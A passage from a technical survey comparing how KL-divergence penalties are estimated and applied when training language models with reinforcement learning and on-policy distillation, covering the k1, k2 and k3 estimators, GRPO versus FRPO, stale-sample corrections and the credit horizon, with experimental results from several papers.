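| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 |

The k3 coefficient never exceeds 1, so a token that the policy has made 150 times more likely is penalized hardly more than one it has made seven times more likely. In the five-token response from the earlier sections, where $\beta$ is 0.1, token 3 has a log-ratio of 2.0, and its penalty falls from 0.20 with k2 to 0.09 with k3. The penalty on token 5, with a log-ratio of 0.5, falls only from 0.05 to 0.04. Token 3, which is responsible for most of the departure, therefore receives a smaller share of the penalty with k3 than with k2.

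The k3 coefficient has no lower bound. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 20% and the policy has reduced this to 1%. When the policy samples the token, k3 pushes its probability back up with a coefficient of −19, compared with −3 for k2. About 99% of k3's average push on the token's logit comes from these rare samples. If 16 responses reach this prefix, there is an 85% chance that none of them continues with the token, in which case the penalty does almost nothing to restore its probability; otherwise, the correction is abrupt.

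In the two-token tree, the reference model picks the rewarded token 1% of the time after A, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the policy picks that token with probability $p$, the reward pushes its logit up by $p(1-p)$ on average, and the k3 loss pushes it down by $0.1\,(p - 0.01)$. These balance at $p = 90.1\%$, whereas the policy reaches 99.55% with the exact KL penalty. At 99.55%, the tokens without a reward have a log-ratio of −5.4, for which k3's coefficient is about −220. Their strong pull back toward the reference model outweighs the weak pressure on the rewarded token.

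After B, the k3 loss stops at 95.2%, compared with 99.995% for exact KL. A route through A therefore earns noticeably less reward than one through B, and the policy picks A 37.9% of the time. It picks A 48.9% of the time with exact local KL and only 2.0% under the full objective. The k3 policy scores 0.754 on reward minus the ordinary KL penalty, slightly above the 0.740 of the exact local penalty but well below the optimum of 0.863. In this example, the estimator's error happens to offset a little of the error from the short horizon.

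Tang and Munos confirmed in simulation that the two losses converge to different optima. They started from the reference model and added random rewards to their 100 options. k3 converged to the optimum for the forward KL, and more samples per update didn't bring it closer to the intended optimum.

Experiments that compare k2 and k3 within the loss change only the formula and keep the horizon at zero. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, again with a $\beta$ of 0.5, both estimators kept the policy close to the reference model, but k2 kept it closer, with slightly more entropy and less variation in rewards and response lengths. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents and trace their evidence, also reports more stable training and better performance after replacing k3 with k2.

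Applying the formula to a whole response makes the problem much worse, because $\ell$ is the sum over its tokens. A total log-ratio of −10, modest for a long response, gives a k3 coefficient of about −22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested sequence-level penalties on diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. With k3, rare but extreme gradient spikes derailed training. Of the three formulas, only k2 made training stable and effective. At the sequence level, k2 also has the full horizon, as the previous section showed.

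### Estimators in the reward

Training follows the correct gradient of the whole-response KL when the reward uses k1, but not when it uses k3, even though k3's average equals the true KL.

The two parts of the gradient add up to the gradient of the KL divergence. Using k3 as a loss gives only the gradient of the token-level forward KL. Putting it in the reward gives the other part, which is the KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so penalizing k3 in the reward pushes the KL divergence down and the forward KL up.

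A KL penalty should raise the probability of the token in the earlier example, which the policy has reduced from 20% to 1%. But the token's k3 value is about 16, which is a large penalty when included in the reward, so training makes the token even rarer. The policy then samples it less often, but k3 grows almost in proportion, so the average downward push doesn't fade. The correct penalties for later tokens also affect this token through the reward, but they don't necessarily offset that push.

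Using k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient with the full horizon, because each use supplies one of the gradient's two parts. This holds for any unbiased estimator of the KL, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

### The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*

The largest comparison of these choices is in *A Comedy of Estimators*, where Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They used RLOO with five responses per problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They tested k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

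| Combination | Horizon of the penalty | Average gradient on fresh samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Rest of the response | KL of the whole response | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Rest of the response | KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | The token itself | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

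With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give different results for 0.1. If noise from the penalty were the only cause, Llama should have been most stable at 0.05, so chance probably played some part. With k3 in the reward, by contrast, both models collapsed at all four values of $\beta$, as one would expect from a penalty that further lowers the probability of rare tokens.

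The researchers then tested the models from the two stable combinations on MATH500 and MATH², which are close to the training problems, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

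The correct gradient consistently does better, but Qwen gained more outside mathematics and Llama gained more within it. The results therefore don't establish that the correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks.

This comparison also changes both the horizon and the divergence, so either could explain the gain. A run with k2 in the loss would have separated the two effects, because it has the same horizon as k3 in the loss and the same divergence as k1 in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* leaves out k2 because its average is biased.

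In an additional experiment, the researchers trained Qwen for 150 steps with a $\beta$ of 0.1, using k1 in the reward, k1 in both the reward and the loss, or k3 in both. All three setups have the correct average gradient and the full horizon. They performed similarly during training, and all of them beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. The formula therefore seems to matter little once the average gradient is right. The result still doesn't show whether k3 in the loss alone falls behind because of its divergence or its horizon.

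A third explanation is that the two stable combinations restrain the policy by different amounts at the same $\beta$. The one that restrains it less could score higher, because larger values of $\beta$ lowered performance in these runs, and training without a penalty did best in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward, but the researchers say these measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

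### When the formulas hardly differ

Tang and Munos used the same training problems with an 8B Llama 3 model, four responses per problem and a $\beta$ of 0.001. They plotted the training reward against the KL divergence from the reference model instead of comparing final scores. The k3 loss and the gradient weighted by the log-ratio gave similar curves. With the k1 loss, the model reached the same reward only at a higher KL, so the penalty did have an effect in this setting.

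Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the KL and the forward KL to be nearly equal. This fits the coefficients above, which differ by only 5% at a log-ratio of 0.1. But it doesn't fully explain the contrast with *A Comedy of Estimators*. A $\beta$ of 0.05 should normally keep the policy closer to the reference model than 0.001 does, so the formulas should agree more, though any remaining difference counts fifty times as much in the update.

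A comparison of two penalties also depends on whether $\beta$ or KL is held fixed. Both penalties can lie on the same curve of reward against KL but stop at different points on it, so a gap between them at a fixed $\beta$ would disappear at a fixed KL.

### Stale samples

All the averages above are correct only if the current policy wrote the responses. This is no longer the case after the first of several updates on one batch, or when separate machines generate responses while training continues. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.4. The batch contains this token half as often as it would if the current policy had written the responses, so an average over the batch gives the token's penalty half the proper weight.

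PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$, which is 2 here, corrects for this. When the penalty is part of the reward, it enters the advantage, so both the ratio and the clipping apply to it. A separate KL loss usually has neither, so it still contributes a gradient for a token whose reward term has reached the clipping limit.

According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative measure of difference but estimates neither KL nor forward KL. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero on fresh samples, so it only adds noise. On stale samples, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the old policy's tokens is no longer zero, and the penalty pushes the policy away from the old one. This may partly explain why *A Comedy of Estimators* found k1 in the loss even less stable when each batch was used for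 several updates.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the missing ratio in GRPO's KL term and derives losses that include it. It also relates k3 to the unnormalized KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one. This version has the extra term $\sum_v \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(v) - \pi(v)\big)$, which is zero when both distributions sum to one. The paper's full method gained up to 6 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on AIME 2024 and 2025. The method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the KL correction alone.

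DeepSeek adopted a similar correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Its penalty at each token is $\rho_t k_3$, and the gradient passes through the ratio as well as through k3:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta(\rho_t k_3) &= \rho_t\big[k_3 + (1 - e^{-\ell_t})\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \\
&= \rho_t\, \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})
\end{aligned}$$

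The exponentials cancel, so the coefficient is the log-ratio multiplied by $\rho_t$, which corrects for the age of the sample. The correction therefore also replaces the forward KL with the intended KL, even on fresh samples, where $\rho_t$ equals 1 but still has a gradient. At a log-ratio of −3, the coefficient changes from −19.1 to −3. One of DeepSeek's main stated reasons for the change is that the original k3 gave very large weights to tokens that the policy had made much rarer, and the noisy updates accumulated until training became unstable.

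If a programmer treats the ratio as a constant, the coefficient is $\rho_t(1 - e^{-\ell_t})$ instead. The samples then have the right weights, but the gradient is still that of the forward KL. Zhang and Ba separate these two effects and offer a simpler formula, K4. It divides the token's probability by a constant copy of itself, then multiplies the quotient by a constant copy of the log-ratio. The quotient always equals 1 but still has a gradient, so K4 has the average of k1 and the gradient of k2.

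A single-token ratio can't correct for the prefixes, which come from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens involved. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few responses would dominate the batch. PPO-style code therefore uses the single-token ratio even when the penalty covers the rest of the response. The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves the horizon at zero.

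Experiments with very stale samples show that a penalty can stabilize training even when its gradient is biased. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports asynchronous runs with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older responses. With a $\beta$ of 0.005, training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, and with no penalty. Runs with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10 showed the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation. All four combinations have biased gradients in this setting, so an unbiased gradient can't explain why two of them were stable.

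### Exact and top-k KL

Computing the KL exactly at each prefix, by summing over the vocabulary, avoids the need to choose among single-token formulas. The sum gives the right value and the right local gradient, and it doesn't depend on which token an old policy sampled. The obstacle is memory, since storing one model's next-token probabilities at two bytes each takes 2.4 gigabytes for a response of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000.

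Zhang and Ba propose a compromise, top-$k$ KL. It computes the terms for the $k$ most likely tokens exactly, then samples one token from the rest of the vocabulary and weights its log-ratio by the total probability of the rest. Setting $k$ to zero gives an ordinary sampled estimate, and setting it to the size of the vocabulary gives the exact KL.

The gradient needs one more correction, because differentiating the exact terms also produces the gradient of the total probability of those $k$ tokens. This extra term would be zero over the whole vocabulary, where the total is always 1, but over only part of it the term moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Zhang and Ba subtract it to make the estimate unbiased, and they also test keeping it to preserve entropy.

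Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer questions with a search engine, using a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The figures are average accuracies over seven datasets, and the top-k versions use $k = 32$.

| Penalty in the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3 from one sampled token | 34.8% |
| Top-k KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k KL with the entropy term | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

On fresh samples, k3 and top-k forward KL have the same average gradient, and both are local. The 7.5-point difference between their results therefore seems to come from noise, which neither a correct average nor a longer horizon would remove. Keeping only the 32 exact terms and dropping the sampled remainder gave 42.2%, so the most likely tokens provided nearly all the benefit for this model.

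With the noise reduced, the forward KL did better than the reverse KL used in the usual objective, until the entropy term closed the gap. Zhang and Ba also measured higher entropy with the forward KL for most of training. The exact gradient of the intended divergence was therefore not the best choice by itself, although this result comes from one small model on one kind of task.

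## Restoring the future cost in GRPO

GRPO penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio, but the training code already has the values needed to include those of later tokens. Yao and colleagues add them back in Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO). In their experiments, FRPO did much better than GRPO's usual penalty on the largest of three models and somewhat worse on the middle one. Zhang and Ba instead recommend a local penalty, but the comparison behind their recommendation changes much more than how many later tokens the penalty includes.

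### The FRPO update

FRPO calculates the advantage from the rewards alone, exactly as GRPO does, and then subtracts the future cost:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} - \beta \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \ell_{i,s}$$

The code sums the log-ratios backwards from the end of the response, leaving out padding, so a single pass gives the sum for every position. Yao and colleagues say the change takes about ten lines. It needs no critic and no extra run of either model. For the five-token response from the earlier sections, the code gives weights that include both the local and future parts of the penalty.

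The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.01, so a future cost of 100 nats cancels an advantage of 1. A response of 8,192 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments, reaches that total if its tokens depart from the reference model by an average of 0.012 nats each.

FRPO also differs from ordinary GRPO in how it corrects for stale samples. PPO's probability ratio and clipping apply to FRPO's penalty, which is part of the token weight, but not to GRPO's separate KL term. Comparing the two methods therefore varies both the horizon of the penalty and the correction for stale samples.

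### Why the order matters

PPO puts the penalty in the reward, and GRPO could do the same by subtracting $\beta$ times a response's total log-ratio from its score before normalizing the group. Yao and colleagues show that this leads to a different objective. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer to a prompt and $K$ the KL divergence of the whole response. With right-or-wrong rewards, large groups and fresh samples, FRPO's average update is

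$$\nabla_\theta\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \beta K\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - \beta\, \nabla_\theta K$$

If the code subtracts the penalty before normalizing, the average update is instead

$$\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma}\, \nabla_\theta\big(p - \beta K\big), \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = p(1-p) - 2\beta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r, D) + \beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(D)$$

where $D$ is the sum of a response's log-ratios. The division now rescales the penalty together with the reward. When the penalties are small, it doubles the KL gradient on a prompt with a pass rate of 50% and multiplies it by ten on a prompt with a pass rate of 99%. The standard deviation also depends on $\beta$, so a change in the coefficient affects the reward part too.

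Yao and colleagues conclude that the penalty should be subtracted after normalization. This follows if the goal is to maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \beta K$. For the ordinary objective, $p - \beta K$, the penalty should be subtracted before normalization, because that keeps the reward and penalty gradients in the right proportion on every prompt. FRPO gives the reward ten times its share on the prompt with a pass rate of 99%. The derivation shows that the two orders optimize different objectives, but not which objective is better.

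They also object that normalizing a penalized reward gives one number for the whole response, so all its tokens share the same KL weight. As with RLOO, this makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shorten the horizon.

Small groups have a more serious problem. The table shows four responses to one prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the penalty subtracted before normalization. Response 1 is the five-token response.

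| Response | Sum of log-ratios | Advantage if only 1 and 2 are correct | Advantage if all four are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.86 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −1.01 | −0.39 |

When two responses are correct and two are wrong, the penalty only adjusts the usual advantages of 1 and −1. When all four are correct, their scores differ only by their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up to the size of the usual advantages. Response 1 is correct but gets a weight of −1.18 on every token, as if it were wrong. A smaller $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels. FRPO would give the same response an advantage of zero and KL weights between −0.24 and −0.03.

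Such groups are common once a model does well. With five responses per prompt and a pass rate of 90%, all five are correct in 59% of groups. Many GRPO implementations skip these groups.

A third possibility is to normalize the penalized reward separately at each token position. Yao and colleagues reject this because responses differ in length. At a late position, only two of the five responses might still have tokens, which is too few for a reliable mean or standard deviation.

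### Experiments with three Qwen3 models

Yao and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They sampled five responses to each problem from the policy and made four updates per batch of 256 problems. The main measure was pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct.

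Putting the KL penalty in the reward before normalization made training collapse on all three models. Yao and colleagues see this as the failure their analysis predicted. Groups with equal rewards are a more specific possible cause, although no run isolates their effect. The long horizon is unlikely to be the cause, because FRPO has the same horizon and didn't collapse. *A Comedy of Estimators* also had stable runs with the long horizon and the log-ratio in the reward, but they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

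The other three methods completed training. The averages below are this report's own calculation from the published scores, with six mathematics benchmarks weighted equally.

| Model | Measure | No KL penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@16 | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 1.7B | Average accuracy | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 4B | pass@16 | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 4B | Average accuracy | 42.5% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
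| 30B-A3B | pass@16 | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |
| 30B-A3B | Average accuracy | 49.9% | 45.7% | 53.6% |

On the 30B model, FRPO beat the loss penalty on every benchmark in both pass@16 and average accuracy. Its pass@16 was 45.2% against 22.0% on AIME 2025, and 96.1% against 90.2% on MATH500. On the 4B model, its pass@16 was lower on AIME 2024 (41.1% against 46.5%) and AIME 2025 (42.2% against 50.9%), and its average accuracy was lower on all six benchmarks. The methods differed little on the 1.7B model. Yao and colleagues suggest that this model may have been close to the limit of its reasoning ability under their training budget, but that doesn't explain why FRPO did worse on the 4B model.

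Part of FRPO's lead over the loss penalty on the 30B model comes from a weak baseline, since the loss penalty did worse than no penalty on every benchmark. FRPO still beat training without a penalty by an average of 8 points in pass@16, so the gain is real for that run, but it is smaller than FRPO's lead over the loss penalty.

The penalties may also differ in size. The published settings include a $\beta$ of 0.01 for FRPO but don't specify one for the loss penalty. Even at the same coefficient, a sum over thousands of log-ratios can put far more pressure on an early token than a single log-ratio does. If the loss used k3, as GRPO implementations commonly do, the two methods also penalized different divergences.

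Stale samples could also explain the 30B result. Yao and colleagues note that the mixture-of-experts model suffers more from the mismatch between the policy that wrote the responses and the one being trained. The probability ratio and clipping apply to FRPO's penalty but not to the loss penalty, so FRPO could have won on this model even if the longer horizon didn't help. A control run that subtracts only $\beta \ell_t$ from the normalized advantage could settle the question, because it would keep FRPO's correction for stale samples but reduce the horizon to zero.

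It is also unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs, because the published standard deviations come only from resampling the answers of a trained model. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With the loss penalty, the 4B model scored 50.9% on AIME 2025 and the 30B model scored 22.0%, which suggests that something other than the choice of horizon strongly affected these runs.

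The training curves fit the purpose of the penalty. FRPO ended with higher entropy on the 30B model and scored lower on a metric that Yao and colleagues use for drift from the reference model. They also report that it typically led to longer responses. *DeepSeek-R1* had warned that a cumulative penalty might discourage long responses, but at a $\beta$ of 0.01 the model evidently still reasoned at length.

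### k1 and k3 in the future sum

FRPO normally sums log-ratios, the k1 formula. Yao and colleagues also tried k3 but argue against it because it is never negative, so a sum of k3 values can only lower a token's weight, while a sum of log-ratios can also raise it. They want a signed quantity that distinguishes helpful departures from harmful ones.

On average, the difference in sign matters less than this suggests, because on fresh samples both sums estimate the same future KL.

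The formulas differ at the token's own position. In Yao and colleagues' derivation, the token's own term should be the plain log-ratio even if the later terms use k3, but the k3 version they describe uses k3 for the token itself too. This amounts to putting k3 in the reward, which made training collapse at larger coefficients in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

With FRPO's coefficient of 0.01, the 1.7B model trained without collapsing. Its final pass@16, averaged over the six benchmarks, was no better with k1 (52.2%) than with k3 (52.4%). The k3 run scored 5 points higher on AIME 2024 and almost 9 points lower on AIME 2025. Yao and colleagues prefer k1 because of the training curves, where the gap between k1 and k3 was largest with the forward KL. The forward KL also did worse overall, which they attribute to entropy that stayed too high for mathematics.

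To offset the one-sided k3 sum, Yao and colleagues subtracted the batch's average KL per token, multiplied by the number of tokens left in the response. With this correction, the average pass@16 for the ordinary KL fell from 52.4% to 47.9%. They suspect that the estimate was too coarse. The correction also isn't a true baseline, because a baseline can't depend on the token it applies to, and the number of tokens left often does. If one choice of token leads to 1,000 more tokens than another, the correction cancels most of the penalty on those extra tokens, which changes the training objective as well as the noise.

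### The case for a local penalty

Zhang and Ba prefer a local penalty for reasoning and agents because responses are long and rewards are reliable. Length is a good reason to worry about the horizon, but reliable rewards only justify a weaker penalty, which a small $\beta$ would achieve at any horizon.

They support the advice with results from the search-engine task they also used to test top-k KL. The figures are again average accuracies over seven datasets. A moving reference is one that slowly follows the policy.

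| Method | KL penalty | Reference model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 5.9% |
| WARP | One number per response, in the reward | Moving | 10.6% |
| GRPO | Local | Fixed | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving reference | Local | Moving | 34.8% |

Zhang and Ba say the low score of WARP, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, confirms their analysis. The moving reference can't explain the low score, because GRPO improved with one. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than the longer sum in its KL term. It is a separate training method built around averaging the weights of policies, and any of the differences could account for the 24-point gap between WARP and GRPO with a moving reference.

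WARP is also a poor substitute for FRPO, because its single KL weight per response includes the noise from past penalties. WARP gained less than 5 points over the untrained model, so the run looks like a general failure to learn and is weak evidence about how many later tokens a working penalty should count. A fairer test would run GRPO twice with the same reference model, once with $\beta \ell_t$ in the token weight and once with $\beta \sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s$, and tune $\beta$ for each.

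The experiment doesn't cover long mathematical reasoning either. Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5B model on mathematics, and the moving reference raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. But they used a local penalty both with and without the moving reference.

Yao and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, report better evidence for Zhang and Ba's position. Their 4B model reasoned about mathematics in responses of up to 8,192 tokens, with rewards from an automatic checker, and the local penalty gave higher average accuracy than FRPO on every benchmark. Zhang and Ba have in mind long responses and reliable rewards like these. But the 30B model had both too, and FRPO did better there, so these conditions can't be enough to determine which penalty works better.

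Zhang and Ba also found that they needed a small penalty to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's parameters. If the penalty only has to keep training stable, a local one may be enough.

### A future KL that is not a penalty

*FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "future KL" for something else. Its method, Future-KL Influenced Policy Optimization, has no KL penalty and no reference model. It compares the current policy with the old policy that wrote the batch, and uses the change to decide which tokens deserve more of the reward:

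$$F_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}, \qquad \tilde A_t = A_t \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(e^{F_t},\, 1,\, 1.2\big)$$

If recent updates have made the rest of the response more likely, the token's advantage grows in magnitude by up to 20%, so the update raises the token's probability more in a correct response and lowers it more in a wrong one. If the rest of the response has become less likely, the advantage doesn't change. FRPO can do the opposite in a correct response, because it lowers a token's weight when the policy makes the later tokens more likely than the reference model does.

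The horizon is also much shorter than FRPO's. The discount halves a token's influence every 32 tokens, so a change 100 tokens ahead counts for 11% and a change 320 tokens ahead for 0.1%. The method has an effect only from the second of the eight updates on each batch, because on the first update the current and old policies are the same and every $F_t$ is zero.

The name is also misleading. Over samples from the old policy, the average log-ratio of the current policy to the old one is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive, but the method relies on individual responses whose sums are positive. Those sums can become unstable, and an early version collapsed after about 70 steps. *FIPO* therefore leaves out tokens whose probability has risen by more than a set factor, typically at least ten.

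With Qwen2.5-32B, *FIPO* raised accuracy over the DAPO baseline from 50% to 56% on AIME 2024 and from 38% to 43% on AIME 2025, while the average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. The gain suggests that sharing the reward unevenly among tokens can help long reasoning. It doesn't show how far a KL penalty should reach, because neither method has one.

A genuine KL penalty can use the sampling policy as its reference, which again raises the question of whether a token's credit should include the KL penalties on later tokens. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* develops the theory of this approach for training on old samples. It shows that improving each next-token distribution separately generally leads to a different policy than improving the distribution over whole responses.

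## Testing short and long credit in distillation

The FRPO experiments combined a KL penalty with a task reward, so their results depend on the balance between the two as well as on the horizon. On-policy distillation removes the task reward. A smaller model, the student, writes the responses, and a stronger model, the teacher, replaces the reference model. The student learns only from the log-ratios between the two models.

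### How on-policy distillation works

Conventional distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text and the teacher grades every token, which is like having a chess teacher grade every move of the novice's own games.

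If $q$ is the teacher, training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q)$, and the log-ratio compares the student's probability for each sampled token with the teacher's. The two horizons give these token weights:

$$w_t^{\text{long}} = -\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s, \qquad w_t^{\text{local}} = -\ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The weights here are the KL parts of the weights from earlier sections, with a coefficient of 1. Because there is no reward to balance against the penalty, a different coefficient would only change the size of the updates. Thinking Machines Lab points out that code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be used for distillation by changing one line, so that the teacher replaces the reference model.

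A local penalty can already locate some mistakes. In one of the post's examples, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable given the reasoning before it. The teacher gives a low probability to the tokens where the reasoning first goes wrong, so their penalty doesn't have to come from later tokens.

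Local penalties also allow training on unfinished responses, since each penalty can be computed as soon as the student writes the token, while the sum of future penalties requires the rest of the response.

### Four comparisons

Besides Thinking Machines Lab, three groups have compared short and long credit horizons in distillation: Tang and Munos; Liu, Lou and colleagues (*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, 2026); and Wang, Yang and colleagues (*GR-OPD*, 2026).

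| Experiment | Teacher and student | Training prompts | Horizons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1 70B to 8B | 7,500 from MATH | Local; rest of response; whole response | Both longer sums lowered KL faster |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-8B-Base | About 77,000 in mathematics | Discount of 0; unspecified larger discounts | Larger discounts brought no improvement |
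| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed teacher to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Polaris, a mathematics set | Local; discounts of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999 | None beat local on AIME 2024; 0.995 and 0.999 collapsed |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B or 32B to Qwen3-1.7B, in five pairings | About 14,000 from DAPO-Math | Local; averages over the response, with a discount of 0.99 or 1 | 0.99 beat local in all five pairings; 1 became unstable |

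Tang and Munos used four responses for each gradient estimate. Among their local versions, the k3 loss made little progress, while the gradient weighted by the log-ratio steadily lowered the KL divergence. Weighting every token by the log-ratio of the whole response worked better still, even though that weight includes noise from past tokens. Dropping the past terms, or subtracting the average of the other responses, helped further. In this run, omitting the future terms, as the local versions do, evidently did more harm than the noise from past tokens.

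Tang and Munos measured the KL divergence itself, which the long-horizon gradient is meant to reduce. The other three groups measured task performance, and a lower KL divergence does not always bring better performance. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3 and Phi-4 models on competition problems that the students currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence in training kept falling. When the training problems were not concentrated on failures, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points. A longer horizon could therefore help the student imitate the teacher without improving its mathematics, so Tang and Munos's results are compatible with the others.

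Thinking Machines Lab mentions larger discounts only in a side note. It calls them "more mathematically correct" but says they did not improve performance in practice, and it doesn't report scores or the values it tried. The post's main experiment shows that a local penalty can be enough for a large gain. A student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after conventional distillation reached 70% after about 150 steps with a discount of zero.

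The sweep by Liu and colleagues is more informative. A discount of $\gamma$ gives later tokens weights that add up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the four settings correspond to roughly 100, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Training collapsed at the two middle settings, where entropy fell and accuracy dropped severely, but not at the shortest or longest. This is odd, because if noise from later tokens were the only cause, the longest setting should have done worst.

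The actual horizons are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues multiply the discount by the lambda of generalized advantage estimation, but the appendix doesn't give lambda's value. If it was 0.95, all four settings reached only 17 to 20 tokens, and we can learn little about long credit by comparing them. Their formula contains no critic, and their standard settings sample one response per prompt, so there is no group average to subtract. The experiment is evidence against adding up later penalties without a baseline, but a well-trained critic might have changed the result.

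The formula is also ambiguous because it defines the sum of future KL terms as a loss. If the code differentiates that sum with the prefixes fixed, the credit stays local, as in GRPO, and the sum only multiplies the local gradients, by larger factors at later positions. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise in the credit of early tokens, which suggests that they used the sum as a weight for each token instead.

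### The noise in a long sum

The usual argument for short credit is that hundreds of later tokens can drown out the effect of the token being judged. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, put a limit on this noise. They assume that no log-ratio exceeds $B$ in absolute value and that no token's log-probability gradient, $g_t$, is longer than $C$. For a response of $T$ tokens,

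$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\, g_t\Big\| \le TBC, \qquad \Big\|\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{T} \ell_s\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)\Big\| \le T^2BC$$

The variance of an estimate can't exceed its average squared norm, so the variance is at most $T^2B^2C^2$ for the local estimate and $T^4B^2C^2$ for the one that gives every token the whole response's log-ratio. Dropping past terms cuts the second bound to about a quarter, but it is still of order $T^4$.

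At 1,000 tokens, the bounds for the local and whole-response estimates differ by a factor of a million. That is a worst case, in which every log-ratio has the largest allowed size and the same sign, and all the gradients point the same way. Typical noise can be roughly estimated by assuming that the log-ratios vary independently from token to token. The variance then grows in proportion to $T$ for the local estimate and $T^3$ for the future cost, or $T^2$ if a baseline removes the average future cost. At 1,000 tokens, the future cost would therefore have hundreds of times the variance of the local estimate even with a good baseline. This is still a serious problem, but more responses and better baselines can reduce it.

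The code also has to enforce the assumption that log-ratios are bounded. A log-ratio has no upper limit as the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero, which is one reason to clip it. Wang and colleagues clip at 5 nats in either direction.

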